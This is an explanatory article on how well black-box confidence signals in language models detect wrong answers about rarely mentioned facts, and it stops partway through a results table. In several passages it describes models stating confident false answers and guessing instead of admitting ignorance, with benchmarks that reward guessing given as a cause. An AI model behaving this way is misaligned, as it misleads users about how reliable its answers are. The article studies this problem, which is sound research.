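# Black-box confidence signals on long-tail and rarely mentioned facts

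## Rare facts and three ways to read a model's confidence

A black-box confidence signal estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be right, using only the text the model returns. A large language model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of it, and it will often answer a factual question whether or not that collection contained the answer. People who use a model through a company's interface often cannot see the probabilities behind each word, let alone the model's internal states. That leaves them three methods: asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, asking the model how sure it is, or showing it its own answer and asking whether the answer is true.

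Researchers developed these methods mostly on trivia and exam questions, which tend to cover widely discussed topics. A long-tail fact appears very few times in the text a model learned from, usually because it concerns a little-known person, place or work. For example, the birthplace of someone who played two seasons of second-division handball may appear on a single page. Researchers disagree about whether the signals still separate right answers from wrong ones on long-tail facts, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how they measure rarity and how they score a confidence signal.

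### Most entities are in the tail

People write about what other people already watch, read and argue over. A hit film gets reviews, news stories, fan pages and plot summaries, each of which prompts more, while a short film that played at one festival gets only a catalogue entry. The same happens with people, towns, books and proteins, so mentions roughly follow a power law, in which a few entities get a large share of all mentions and most get hardly any.

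*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic publishing and general knowledge. It ranks all entities of one kind from most to least popular. The entities that supply the first third of the total popularity are the head, those that supply the second third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. In the paper's example, twelve entities have a total popularity of 24, so each third is 8. The one entity that scores 8 is the head, the three that score 4, 2 and 2 are the torso, and the eight that score 1 each are the tail.

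Real databases are far more lopsided. With user votes on the film site IMDb as the popularity score, 767 titles fill the head, 4,113 fill the torso, and about 7.5 million titles, or 99.94% of them, are tail. The tail's share depends on how popularity is measured. Sun and colleagues used votes, ratings or citations where they had them and otherwise counted how many works or database records an entity had, and those counts gave tails of only 82 or 83%. The split is also relative to the database, and even a well-cited paper is obscure by the standards of the web. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly answered 15.8% of the questions about *head* entities in academic publishing, not much better than its 10.9% on the *tail* of the film questions.

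Across all subjects, GPT-4 got 40.3% of head questions right, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions. The prompt allowed "unsure" as an answer, and GPT-4 used it much more on rare entities, declining 36.3% of head questions and 65.1% of tail questions, so its share of wrong answers fell toward the tail. Meta's Llama 2 70B, given the same prompt, declined a little over half the questions in every group, and its share of wrong answers rose from 30.3% on the head to 38.6% on the tail. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63% on the head to 54% on the tail, while Llama 2's fell from 35% to 14%.

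### Counting how rare a fact is

The first systematic evidence that accuracy falls with rarity came in late 2022, from two groups that measured rarity differently.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured an entity's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. They used the page views of the question's subject and ignored those of the answer, so that the predictor would be available before the answer is known. Their dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a database of structured facts, with one question template for each of 16 relations such as occupation or director. On the 4,000 least popular questions, two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 15% and 16% right, and OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci-003 got 19%. Larger models did better mainly on entities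 with more than 10,000 views a month. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo.

Some questions about rare entities were still easy. A surname can reveal a nationality, and "red" is a decent guess when the question asks for a colour. For questions about an entity's country, accuracy was high and did not depend on the entity's popularity. A model can therefore be reliably right about an entity that its training text barely mentioned.

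Two other Wikipedia measures serve the same purpose as page views. Backlinks are links from other articles to the entity's article, and EntityQuestions, an older dataset that Mallen and colleagues also tested, used them. Sitelinks are Wikidata's links from an entity to its page in each language edition, so their number is roughly the number of Wikipedias that cover it. Both measures depend on what editors write and link rather than on what people read, so they can differ from page views. For example, a supporting actor in last month's hit may have a great many views but a short article that no others link to. All three measures are easy to collect, and they work even for models whose developers keep the training text secret.

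In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran entity-linking software, which matches names in text to database entries, over 2.1 terabytes of public training corpora. This took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" This count is the fact's relation popularity, whereas entity popularity is based on Dante alone. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000.

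Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators who could read the relevant background text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had already done poorly on them. The causal evidence is therefore strong for common facts but provides little information about whether a model gains much from one mention or from five.

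According to the same work, most questions in TriviaQA, a quiz dataset used in many confidence studies, are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. A good result for a confidence signal on TriviaQA therefore mainly shows how well it works on well-covered facts.

These accuracies are from 2022 and 2023 models and are now out of date. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds that low frequency is necessary but not sufficient to define the tail, and divides the tail into linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal kinds.

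### Popularity is only a proxy

Page views measure how many people look up an entity, not how often a particular fact about it appears in the text a model learns from. A head of government may have millions of page views even if the name of their primary school appeared only once, in a local newspaper, while an obscure novelist's birthplace may appear in dozens of copied database pages.

For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the mentions of entities throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", then trained small models on that text alone. The number of passages that contain both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy on PopQA better than page views did. They also tested plain text search, the usual shortcut when a corpus is open. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that say only "the Bills", and a search for "Buffalo"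 also returns passages about the city and the animal. When they searched for every known alias of an entity, ignoring case, precision fell to 27% as the number of retrieved passages grew, compared with more than 97% for retrieval with their labels.

The proxies are weakest for rare facts, which are the ones of interest here. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the question entity and the answer entity appear together in fewer than five documents, counting the question entity alone no longer predicts accuracy. Their count of shared documents is also rough. In a check of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so a fact with three counted documents may really have one or none. They also discarded every question with a count of zero as a probable linking error, so their curves leave out facts that are absent from the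 training text. A study that sorts questions into bins by popularity will put some obscure facts about famous people in its top bin and some easily guessed facts about obscure people in its bottom one, which probably makes any trend look flatter than it is.

### Agreement among samples

To measure sample agreement, a user puts the same question to the model M times with randomness switched on, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share of the largest group:

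agreement = max over groups k of (n_k / M)

where n_k is the number of answers in group k. The cost is M calls to the model plus the work of grouping. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used ten samples and saw no meaningful gain in calibration from twenty.

How often a model repeats its answer depends on the prompt as well as the question. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT 1,200 of their questions again at the least random setting available, and it changed its answer on 18% of them. It changed 4% when they asked for brief answers, and 1% when they also allowed "unsure". Studies that measure agreement under different instructions may therefore be measuring rather different things.

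Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of groups and not just the largest. Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned it into a detector for what they call confabulations, meaning answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that another random draw could give a different one. With p_k = n_k / M, the formula is

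SE = − Σ p_k ln p_k

The entropy is 0 when all M samples agree and ln M when no two do, which is 2.30 for ten samples. The unit is the nat, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The original version weights each answer by its word probabilities, so it needs more than the model's text. Farquhar and colleagues also give a discrete version that uses only the counts, as above, and found that it performs about as well.

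Two answers belong in the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The procedure compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group until it finds a match, and opens a new group if there is none. Ten samples require between 9 and 45 comparisons, each checked in both directions, so grouping takes up to 90 small judgments in addition to the ten sampling calls. Farquhar and colleagues make one further call at low randomness to get the answer whose correctness they score.

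Grouping can also go wrong. One of their examples is a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The procedure put these in separate groups, so the entropy was high although the model had the right answer. Birthplaces can cause the same problem, since a village, its district and the nearest city can all be fair answers. The opposite failure occurs when the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, which neither agreement nor entropy can detect.

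### Asking the model

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. A number is used directly as the score. Tian and colleagues compared several ways to get it. In the one-stage form, the model gives its answer and a probability together, which takes one call. In the two-stage form, it answers first and rates the answer in a second turn, which takes two. In either form, the model can give several guesses with a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability becomes the answer, and that probability becomes the confidence. A model can also choose from a list of phrases ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues turned the phrases into numbers either with a survey of 123 people or by checking how often the model was right when it used each phrase.

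Asking a model to state its confidence takes the least compute of the three methods, but the stated number also has the least clear connection to what the model does when it answers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that the number may reflect a learned style of communication instead of the model's real uncertainty. They also describe a variant in which the model must spread 100% over its candidate answers plus "None of the above". That last option seems useful for rare facts, because the true answer may well be missing from the model's list.

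In self-evaluation the user shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, set this up as a two-option question. The prompt repeats the original question, gives the proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True". They could read it directly from the model's internal numbers. Someone outside has to estimate it by asking n times and counting:

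P(True) ≈ (number of "True" verdicts) / n

This takes 1 + n calls, or 11 with the ten verdicts that Tian and colleagues collected. Wang and Zhang describe a version with fewer calls that asks once and scores "correct" as 1, "incorrect" as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them, which helped noticeably on short-answer questions. Including the samples makes the method a hybrid, since the model's judgment can now depend on whether they agree.

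### One obscure athlete

Suppose a user asks ten times where a little-known athlete was born. Five answers name one town, three name a second and two name a third. The agreement on the top answer is 5/10 = 0.5. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats

Agreement and entropy come from the same ten calls but measure different things. If five answers had named one town and the other five had each named a different town, agreement would still be 0.5, but entropy would be 1.50.

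Now the user asks the model how sure it is of the first town, and it replies 90%. The ten answers suggested roughly even odds, and neither figure is the chance that the athlete was born there. The true birthplace could still be the town that came up twice, or one that never came up. To find out which signal to trust, someone has to look up the birthplaces of many such athletes and score both signals against them.

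### Calibration and ranking

There are two quite different ways to do the scoring. Calibration asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin between accuracy and mean confidence:

ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

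Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. Ranking is only about whether right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both overconfidence and ranking. It is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a signal that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

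Suppose a model answers ten questions about obscure athletes and gets three right. It states 95% confidence in two of the right answers, and 85% in the third right answer and all seven wrong ones. Of the 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 14 and ties in 7. Counting each tie as half gives a respectable AUROC of 17.5/21 = 0.83. But the average stated confidence is 87%, while the accuracy is 30%. Only one of the eight answers given 85% confidence is right.

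| Signal on the same ten questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence as given | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| The constant 30% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence after rescaling (95% becomes 100%, 85% becomes 12.5%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The constant 30% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. It even beats the raw stated confidence on the Brier score. Tian and colleagues make the same point about ECE with a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always gives 50%. The last row shows why many researchers care more about ranking: a simple rescaling can correct the numbers of a signal that ranks well, but it can't make a constant informative. Fitting the rescaling requires questions with known answers, and a scale fitted on famous athletes could leave confidence about obscure ones as inflated as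 before. A low ECE over a mixed set can hide this, since answers about famous and obscure athletes may have the same score but very different chances of being right (statisticians call the resulting error grouping loss).

Semantic entropy is not a probability, so it must be converted to one before ECE can be computed. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions with known answers to fit conversions of this kind. Papers also compute ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Tian and colleagues define it with squared gaps, so their values are not directly comparable.

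AUROC ignores how often the model is right overall, which matters most on rare facts. Suppose a filter lets through 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On 1,000 questions where the model is right 60% of the time, it passes 480 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 86% of what the user sees is correct. On 1,000 questions where the model is right 6% of the time, which is about what Llama 2 70B managed on the tail questions of Head-to-Tail, the same filter passes 48 right answers and 188 wrong ones. Only about 20% of what the user sees is then correct, even though the ranking is just as good.

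## The view that a model's answers reveal what it does not know

The filter in the last example separated right answers from wrong ones equally well on common and rare facts. Statistics gives us good reason to hope that real signals behave the same way. A model that never learned someone's birthday has no grounds for favouring any date, so it spreads its probability thinly over many dates and its answer changes from sample to sample. If it did learn the birthday, it gives most of its probability to one date and keeps repeating it.

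Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each answer is plausible on its own, but someone who saw all three would not trust any of them.

### From facts seen once to a floor on false statements

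The theory behind this view began as an explanation of why models make things up. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) studied arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a person's birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

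The argument starts from the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the number of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, drawn at random from everything people write about birthdays. Of these, 800 repeat the birthdays of well-known people. The other 200 are singleton facts, birthdays that appear only once in the text, perhaps in an obituary. The estimated chance that the next mention gives a birthday missing from the text is then 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

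To estimate this, pull one of the 1,000 mentions out at random and treat it as the next one. It is new relative to the other 999 exactly when it was a singleton, which happens 200 times in 1,000. So

probability of an unseen fact ≈ (facts seen exactly once) / n = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

The error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the distribution of the facts.

The next step uses calibration, which here concerns the probabilities with which a model generates statements, not a confidence number it reports. All possible birthday statements can be sorted into groups so that the model gives every statement in a group the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability equals that group's share of what people really write.

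In real text, true birthdays that don't appear in the training data make up 20% of the total probability. Nothing in the training data distinguishes them from unseen false birthdays, and each person has 364 false dates and one true date. Any group that contains the unseen true birthdays therefore contains hundreds of times as many false ones. The group's probability must total 20%, split equally among its statements, so 364/365 of it goes to false dates. The model therefore states a false birthday about 19.9% of the time.

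In general, for any learning algorithm,

rate of false statements ≥ share of singleton facts − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections can be large. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Their version holds with 99% probability, and its corrections for birthdays come to 2/364 + (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With N = 1,000 that is about 2.4, far more than the 0.20 it is subtracted from, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate for the toy example, and 20% is only the rate to expect. With 100 million examples and the same share of singletons, the corrections total 0.02, and a calibrated model is guaranteed to err at least 18% of the time. This minimum could not be much higher, since Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can be calibrated and still err at no more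 than roughly the singleton rate.

A model could reproduce all 200 singletons perfectly. Their number only measures how many birthdays the text has missed. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear several times. Yet models invent titles of research articles, even though most real titles appear in many places online. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The theory therefore explains errors on facts absent from the training text better than errors on facts that appear two or five times, which make up much of the long tail.

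### Why sampling exposes a calibrated guess

A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365. At temperature 1, the model draws each answer with exactly the probability it assigns. If a user samples ten answers at this setting, there is an 88% chance that all ten dates differ, in which case semantic entropy reaches its maximum for ten samples, 2.30 nats. The chance that all ten agree is (1/365)^9, or about 1 in 10^23.

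On most questions, a model's guesses are less evenly spread than this. If a footballer has a Norwegian name, Oslo is a sensible guess for the birthplace, and a model might give it a probability of 40%. About four samples in ten would then name Oslo. If the model is calibrated on questions of this kind, Oslo is correct for 40% of such footballers, so the agreement rate is still the right confidence to act on. Likewise, an answer with a probability of 95% would be wrong only one time in twenty. The view depends on calibration, which makes agreement informative even when guesses cluster.

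The reason to expect calibration is the way developers train models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. Take any set A of statements. Let q(A) be the model's total probability for the set and p(A) the set's share of real text. Now multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by a factor s and rescale everything so that it still sums to 1. The loss becomes

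L(s) = constant − p(A) ln s + ln(1 − q(A) + s·q(A))

and its slope at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A). If the model gives the set too much probability, the slope is positive, and training can reduce the loss by lowering s. It stops gaining only when q(A) equals p(A).

Kalai and colleagues apply this argument to the set of statements to which the model gives more than a fixed threshold probability. Their lower bound requires calibration on that set only. A user who estimates confidence from repeated samples needs much more. The answers a model gives 95% of the time must be right 95% of the time, and likewise for 60% and 20%. The same algebra applies to each of those sets if the model is flexible enough to adjust them separately. But proving that calibrated models make false statements doesn't prove that sampling detects them.

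### What the argument assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume a world that doesn't change, training documents drawn independently from it, at most one arbitrary fact per document, and no false statements in the training text. They chose these conditions to favor the model, since messier data should produce more errors. False training text can also make errors harder to detect, because a model that has read the wrong birthplace on several websites may repeat it in every sample.

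They also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones. That holds for birthdays and article titles but not for a question such as "Was she born in Europe?", where a model with no relevant information would give matching answers more than half the time by chance.

The most important assumption is a cap on the probability of any one unseen fact. In its strict form, once the training data are fixed, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A relaxed form lets the likeliest unseen statement be up to r times as likely as the average, which multiplies one of the corrections by r and so weakens the floor. The cap keeps the probability of any single guess low. It fails when the name or profession in a question points strongly to one answer, though Kalai and Vempala note that a model may err less in such cases because it can learn the pattern. If the pattern is real, a concentrated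 guess is usually right and does not harm the confidence signal. The signal becomes unreliable when a model favours an answer more than the evidence warrants, which only calibration rules out.

### Experiments on singleton facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it and are simple enough to control completely. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns could set the share of singleton facts anywhere from none to all by changing how often records repeated. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any record outside the true set counted as false.

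The share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%. Miscalibration had to rise too, because when every fact is a singleton, the bound permits a false rate of 50% only if miscalibration is also near 50 points. The theory's predicted direction is therefore right in this setting, though the false rate in a real model could be well below the singleton share.

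Miao and Kearns then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, deliberately making the model less calibrated. This cut false statements by up to 40%, with significant reductions in six of eight configurations. The improvement is a problem for anyone who estimates confidence from samples, because it came from reducing calibration, the property that makes sample frequencies meaningful. They measured how often models made false statements but did not check whether those statements varied between samples.

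### Tests that reward guessing

None of this explains why a model that spreads its probability thinly over 365 dates names one of them instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores an average of 1/365 of a point more than "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess when it doesn't know.

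They propose writing a confidence target t into each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability c of being right then expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, so guessing pays only above 90%. Asking the same questions at several targets would also show, through text alone, how confident the model acts.

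If training rewarded models for concealing uncertainty, a single answer will conceal it. Repeated sampling can still reveal it, as long as the model draws each guess independently from the same distribution, with probability spread thinly over many answers.

### The founding experiments

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them not fine-tuned after pretraining. The largest model was right far more often on answers that it gave a P(True) above 50% than on its answers overall, and this gap widened with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, but calibration improved with 20 examples. The models also underused a "none of the above" option, which weakens the case for offering one in questions about rare facts.

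They also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, based on the question alone. The training labels came from 30 sampled answers to each question. Someone outside the company can't do this, because it requires changing the model, but it tests whether ignorance is detectable before the model answers. On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. After the same training on trivia only, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.624 on school maths problems and 0.606 on completing the last word of a story. The ability to recognise ignorance carried over in part to unfamiliar tasks, but calibration on them was often poor.

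Two years later, Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other methods on 30 combinations of task and model, using open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. This result is also their best argument that wrong answers mostly vary. Semantic entropy misses repeated errors, but the classifier could in principle learn to recognise them, so the classifier should have scored higher if most errors had been repeated ones.

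Their test with GPT-4 came closest to the long tail. They had it write biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little written about them online, and labelled 150 claims by hand as true or false. Sampling whole biographies again would not have worked well, since one version might discuss a person's family and the next their career, so they turned each claim into questions it might answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropy over the questions. This text-only version had a higher AUROC than both a direct question about whether the claim was true and an adapted P(True). It was also more accurate on the remaining claims until the filter had rejected about 20% of the questions. The signal can therefore work on people with little written about them, but the test had no matching set of famous people, so it can't show whether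 the signal works less well on obscure people.

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), made it possible to compare the signals directly. It contains 4,326 short questions that each have a single answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses was wrong. The best model they tested, o1-preview, answered 42.7% correctly.

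"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" tested calibration in two ways. The first was to ask each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but fell well short of it, so the models were consistently overconfident. The second was to ask each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compare how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. The theory predicts this behaviour for a calibrated model, and o1-preview had been through extensive further training after pretraining.

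SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, but not facts that occur only once. Wei and colleagues required sources from two different websites for every answer, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. The plots pool all the questions, so they don't show whether answer frequency matched accuracy as well for the rarest facts as for the rest.

### How newer models do

Stated confidence has improved considerably since then, at least in the best models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private four-option multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and a probability. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the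 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. Newer models did not always score better, since Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation.

Two of the four question types bear on rare facts. Word-lookup questions ask for something like the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book, and "unknowable" questions ask for things that no model could have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated about 25% confidence and were right more often than that. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these, but it was severely overconfident on word lookup. Calibration is therefore easier on obviously unanswerable questions than on questions about a text the model has partly absorbed, which are closer to questions about long-tail facts.

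The word-lookup results need careful interpretation. Several OpenAI models and the Gemini 2.5 models often refused these questions on copyright grounds, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored every refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Refusing to quote a novel therefore received the same score as admitting ignorance. The four answer options also make 25% the obvious confidence for a model that has no idea, whereas a user who asks for a birthplace provides no such list.

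In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared all three signals on 99 open questions from TriviaQA and checked the wrong answers by hand. They measured agreement as the share of three extra samples that matched the original answer.

| AUROC on the same 99 questions | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
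| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement among three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement came last for both models, the opposite of what this view implies. This is partly because three samples allow only four possible scores, and probably also because of the questions. TriviaQA covers well-documented facts, as Kandpal and colleagues found, and these strong models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Their few errors are more likely to be shared misconceptions than gaps in knowledge, and several did recur in all three extra samples. With only nine errors for one model and eight for the other, the table is weak evidence about common facts and hardly any about rare ones.

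### Uncertainty about famous and obscure people

A more direct measurement of how scatter changes with popularity comes from a paper with another purpose. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, built a detector that marks which parts of a long answer are uncertain. To train it they needed an uncertainty score for each claim, and they got one from repeated samples. They had Qwen3-14B, an open model, write one answer at the least random setting and 20 more at temperature 1. A second model split the first answer into claims and judged whether each of the 20 samples supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The score is

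uncertainty = contradicting samples / (contradicting + supporting samples)

They looked nothing up, so this is a form of sample agreement that anyone can compute from text alone.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the people in the biographies by Wikipedia page views. In the raw training data, average uncertainty was 0.16 for head entities (more than 100,000 views a month) and 0.48 for tail entities (fewer than 10,000). Among other samples that either supported or contradicted a claim about a tail entity, nearly half contradicted it on average. The theory predicts this pattern. The gap nearly vanishes in the test set, at 0.29 for the head and 0.31 for the tail, because Zhang and colleagues balanced that set across levels of uncertainty.

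The scoring may understate the difference. It left out samples that did not mention a claim, and dropped any claim that no sample addressed. If the model invents a detail about an obscure person and none of the other 20 samples addresses it, the detail gets no score.

The detector reads the model's hidden states, so it isn't a black-box signal. Its AUROC of 0.937 on tail entities, against 0.953 on head entities, measures how well it predicts the sampling score, not how well it finds false claims. To see how uncertainty relates to error, Zhang and colleagues had five people judge 2,000 claims from all their domains. The judges found errors in 5.8% of claims in the lowest band of uncertainty and 87.6% of those in the highest, which strongly supports reading scatter as a sign of error. The paper does not report these judgments separately for famous and obscure people. Uncertainty clearly rises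 toward the tail, but it remains open whether it still separates true claims from false ones there.

The text-only signals did much worse than the hidden-state detector on the same human judgments. In total, 18.6% of claims were wrong. Discarding the most uncertain fifth of claims lowered this to 10.5% with the hidden-state detector. It fell only to 16.1% with SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with ten other samples, to 16.4% with stated confidence and to 16.8% with P(True). The comparison puts these three methods at a disadvantage, because each gave one score to a whole answer and Zhang and colleagues applied it to every claim in that answer. Another problem with P(True) was that the model judged 93.8% of claims to be true.

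### What post-training has to leave intact

Almost all models in use have gone through post-training after pretraining. Post-training includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the answers that people or tests rate highly), and the argument from the prediction loss no longer applies there. OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and Vempala and by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and much worse calibration after it.

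The view can still hold if post-training mainly sharpens the model's probabilities, making likely answers likelier by about the same rule everywhere. Kadavath and colleagues found something like that in 2022. Their models looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning, but sampling at temperature 2.5 largely corrected this on three different evaluations. Sharpening of that strength raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales. Suppose a pretrained model gives three possible birthplaces 50%, 30% and 20%. After sharpening, it gives them 72%, 20% and 7%. Samples now overstate how sure the model is, but they still disagree, and a fact to which the model first gave 90% still produces more agreement. An even spread over 365 dates doesn't change. The ranking of facts by agreement would mostly stay the same, and a user could correct the numbers by rescaling them or by raising the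 temperature, though the interface that Meyer and colleagues used for Claude Sonnet 5 didn't allow users to raise it.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't repair, and developers now do far more of it than in 2022. The answer frequencies of o1-preview suggest that a heavily trained model can stay close to calibrated, but that is one model from 2024. Post-training can also teach a model to decline questions on which its samples would disagree, which removes some of the guesses that sampling would have exposed. Sampling would fail if a model learned a default answer. For example, if rewards for sounding definite led a model to say 1 January whenever it didn't know a birthday, all ten samples would agree on the wrong date, and raising the temperature would not restore the even spread of dates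 it had after pretraining.

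## The view that confidence fails most where facts are rarest

A model's confidence can fall as facts get rarer and still mislead people, because its accuracy can fall faster. Suppose a model is 95% confident and 90% accurate on questions about famous people, but 80% confident and 20% accurate on questions about obscure ones. Its confidence is lower for obscure people, as the theory predicts, but its overconfidence grows from 5 percentage points to 60.

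On this view, real models behave roughly like that, so their confidence is least reliable on the long tail. Badhe and colleagues say in their survey that errors rise steadily as popularity drops, while confidence does not fall in proportion. They take this claim from another group's work, so the case for it rests on experiments that measured confidence and accuracy on the same questions.

### Films, songs and basketball players

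Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*. They built three sets of questions from Wikidata, which ask who directed a film (8,184 questions after filtering), who performed a song (852) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,136).

The study measured popularity in three ways. Question popularity is the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the film, song or player. Answer popularity is the same count for the correct director, performer or city. Relation popularity is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. Films are the best-known subjects and players the most obscure. The order is reversed for the answers, with cities covered far more than film directors.

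Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT) each answered every question. Ni and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer. The table gives mean confidence, then accuracy, both in percent, with the gap in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.8, 94.8 (4) | 94.8, 73.4 (21) | 79.1, 34.9 (44) |
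| Llama 3 8B | 90.7, 72.7 (18) | 79.7, 39.0 (41) | 60.1, 13.4 (47) |
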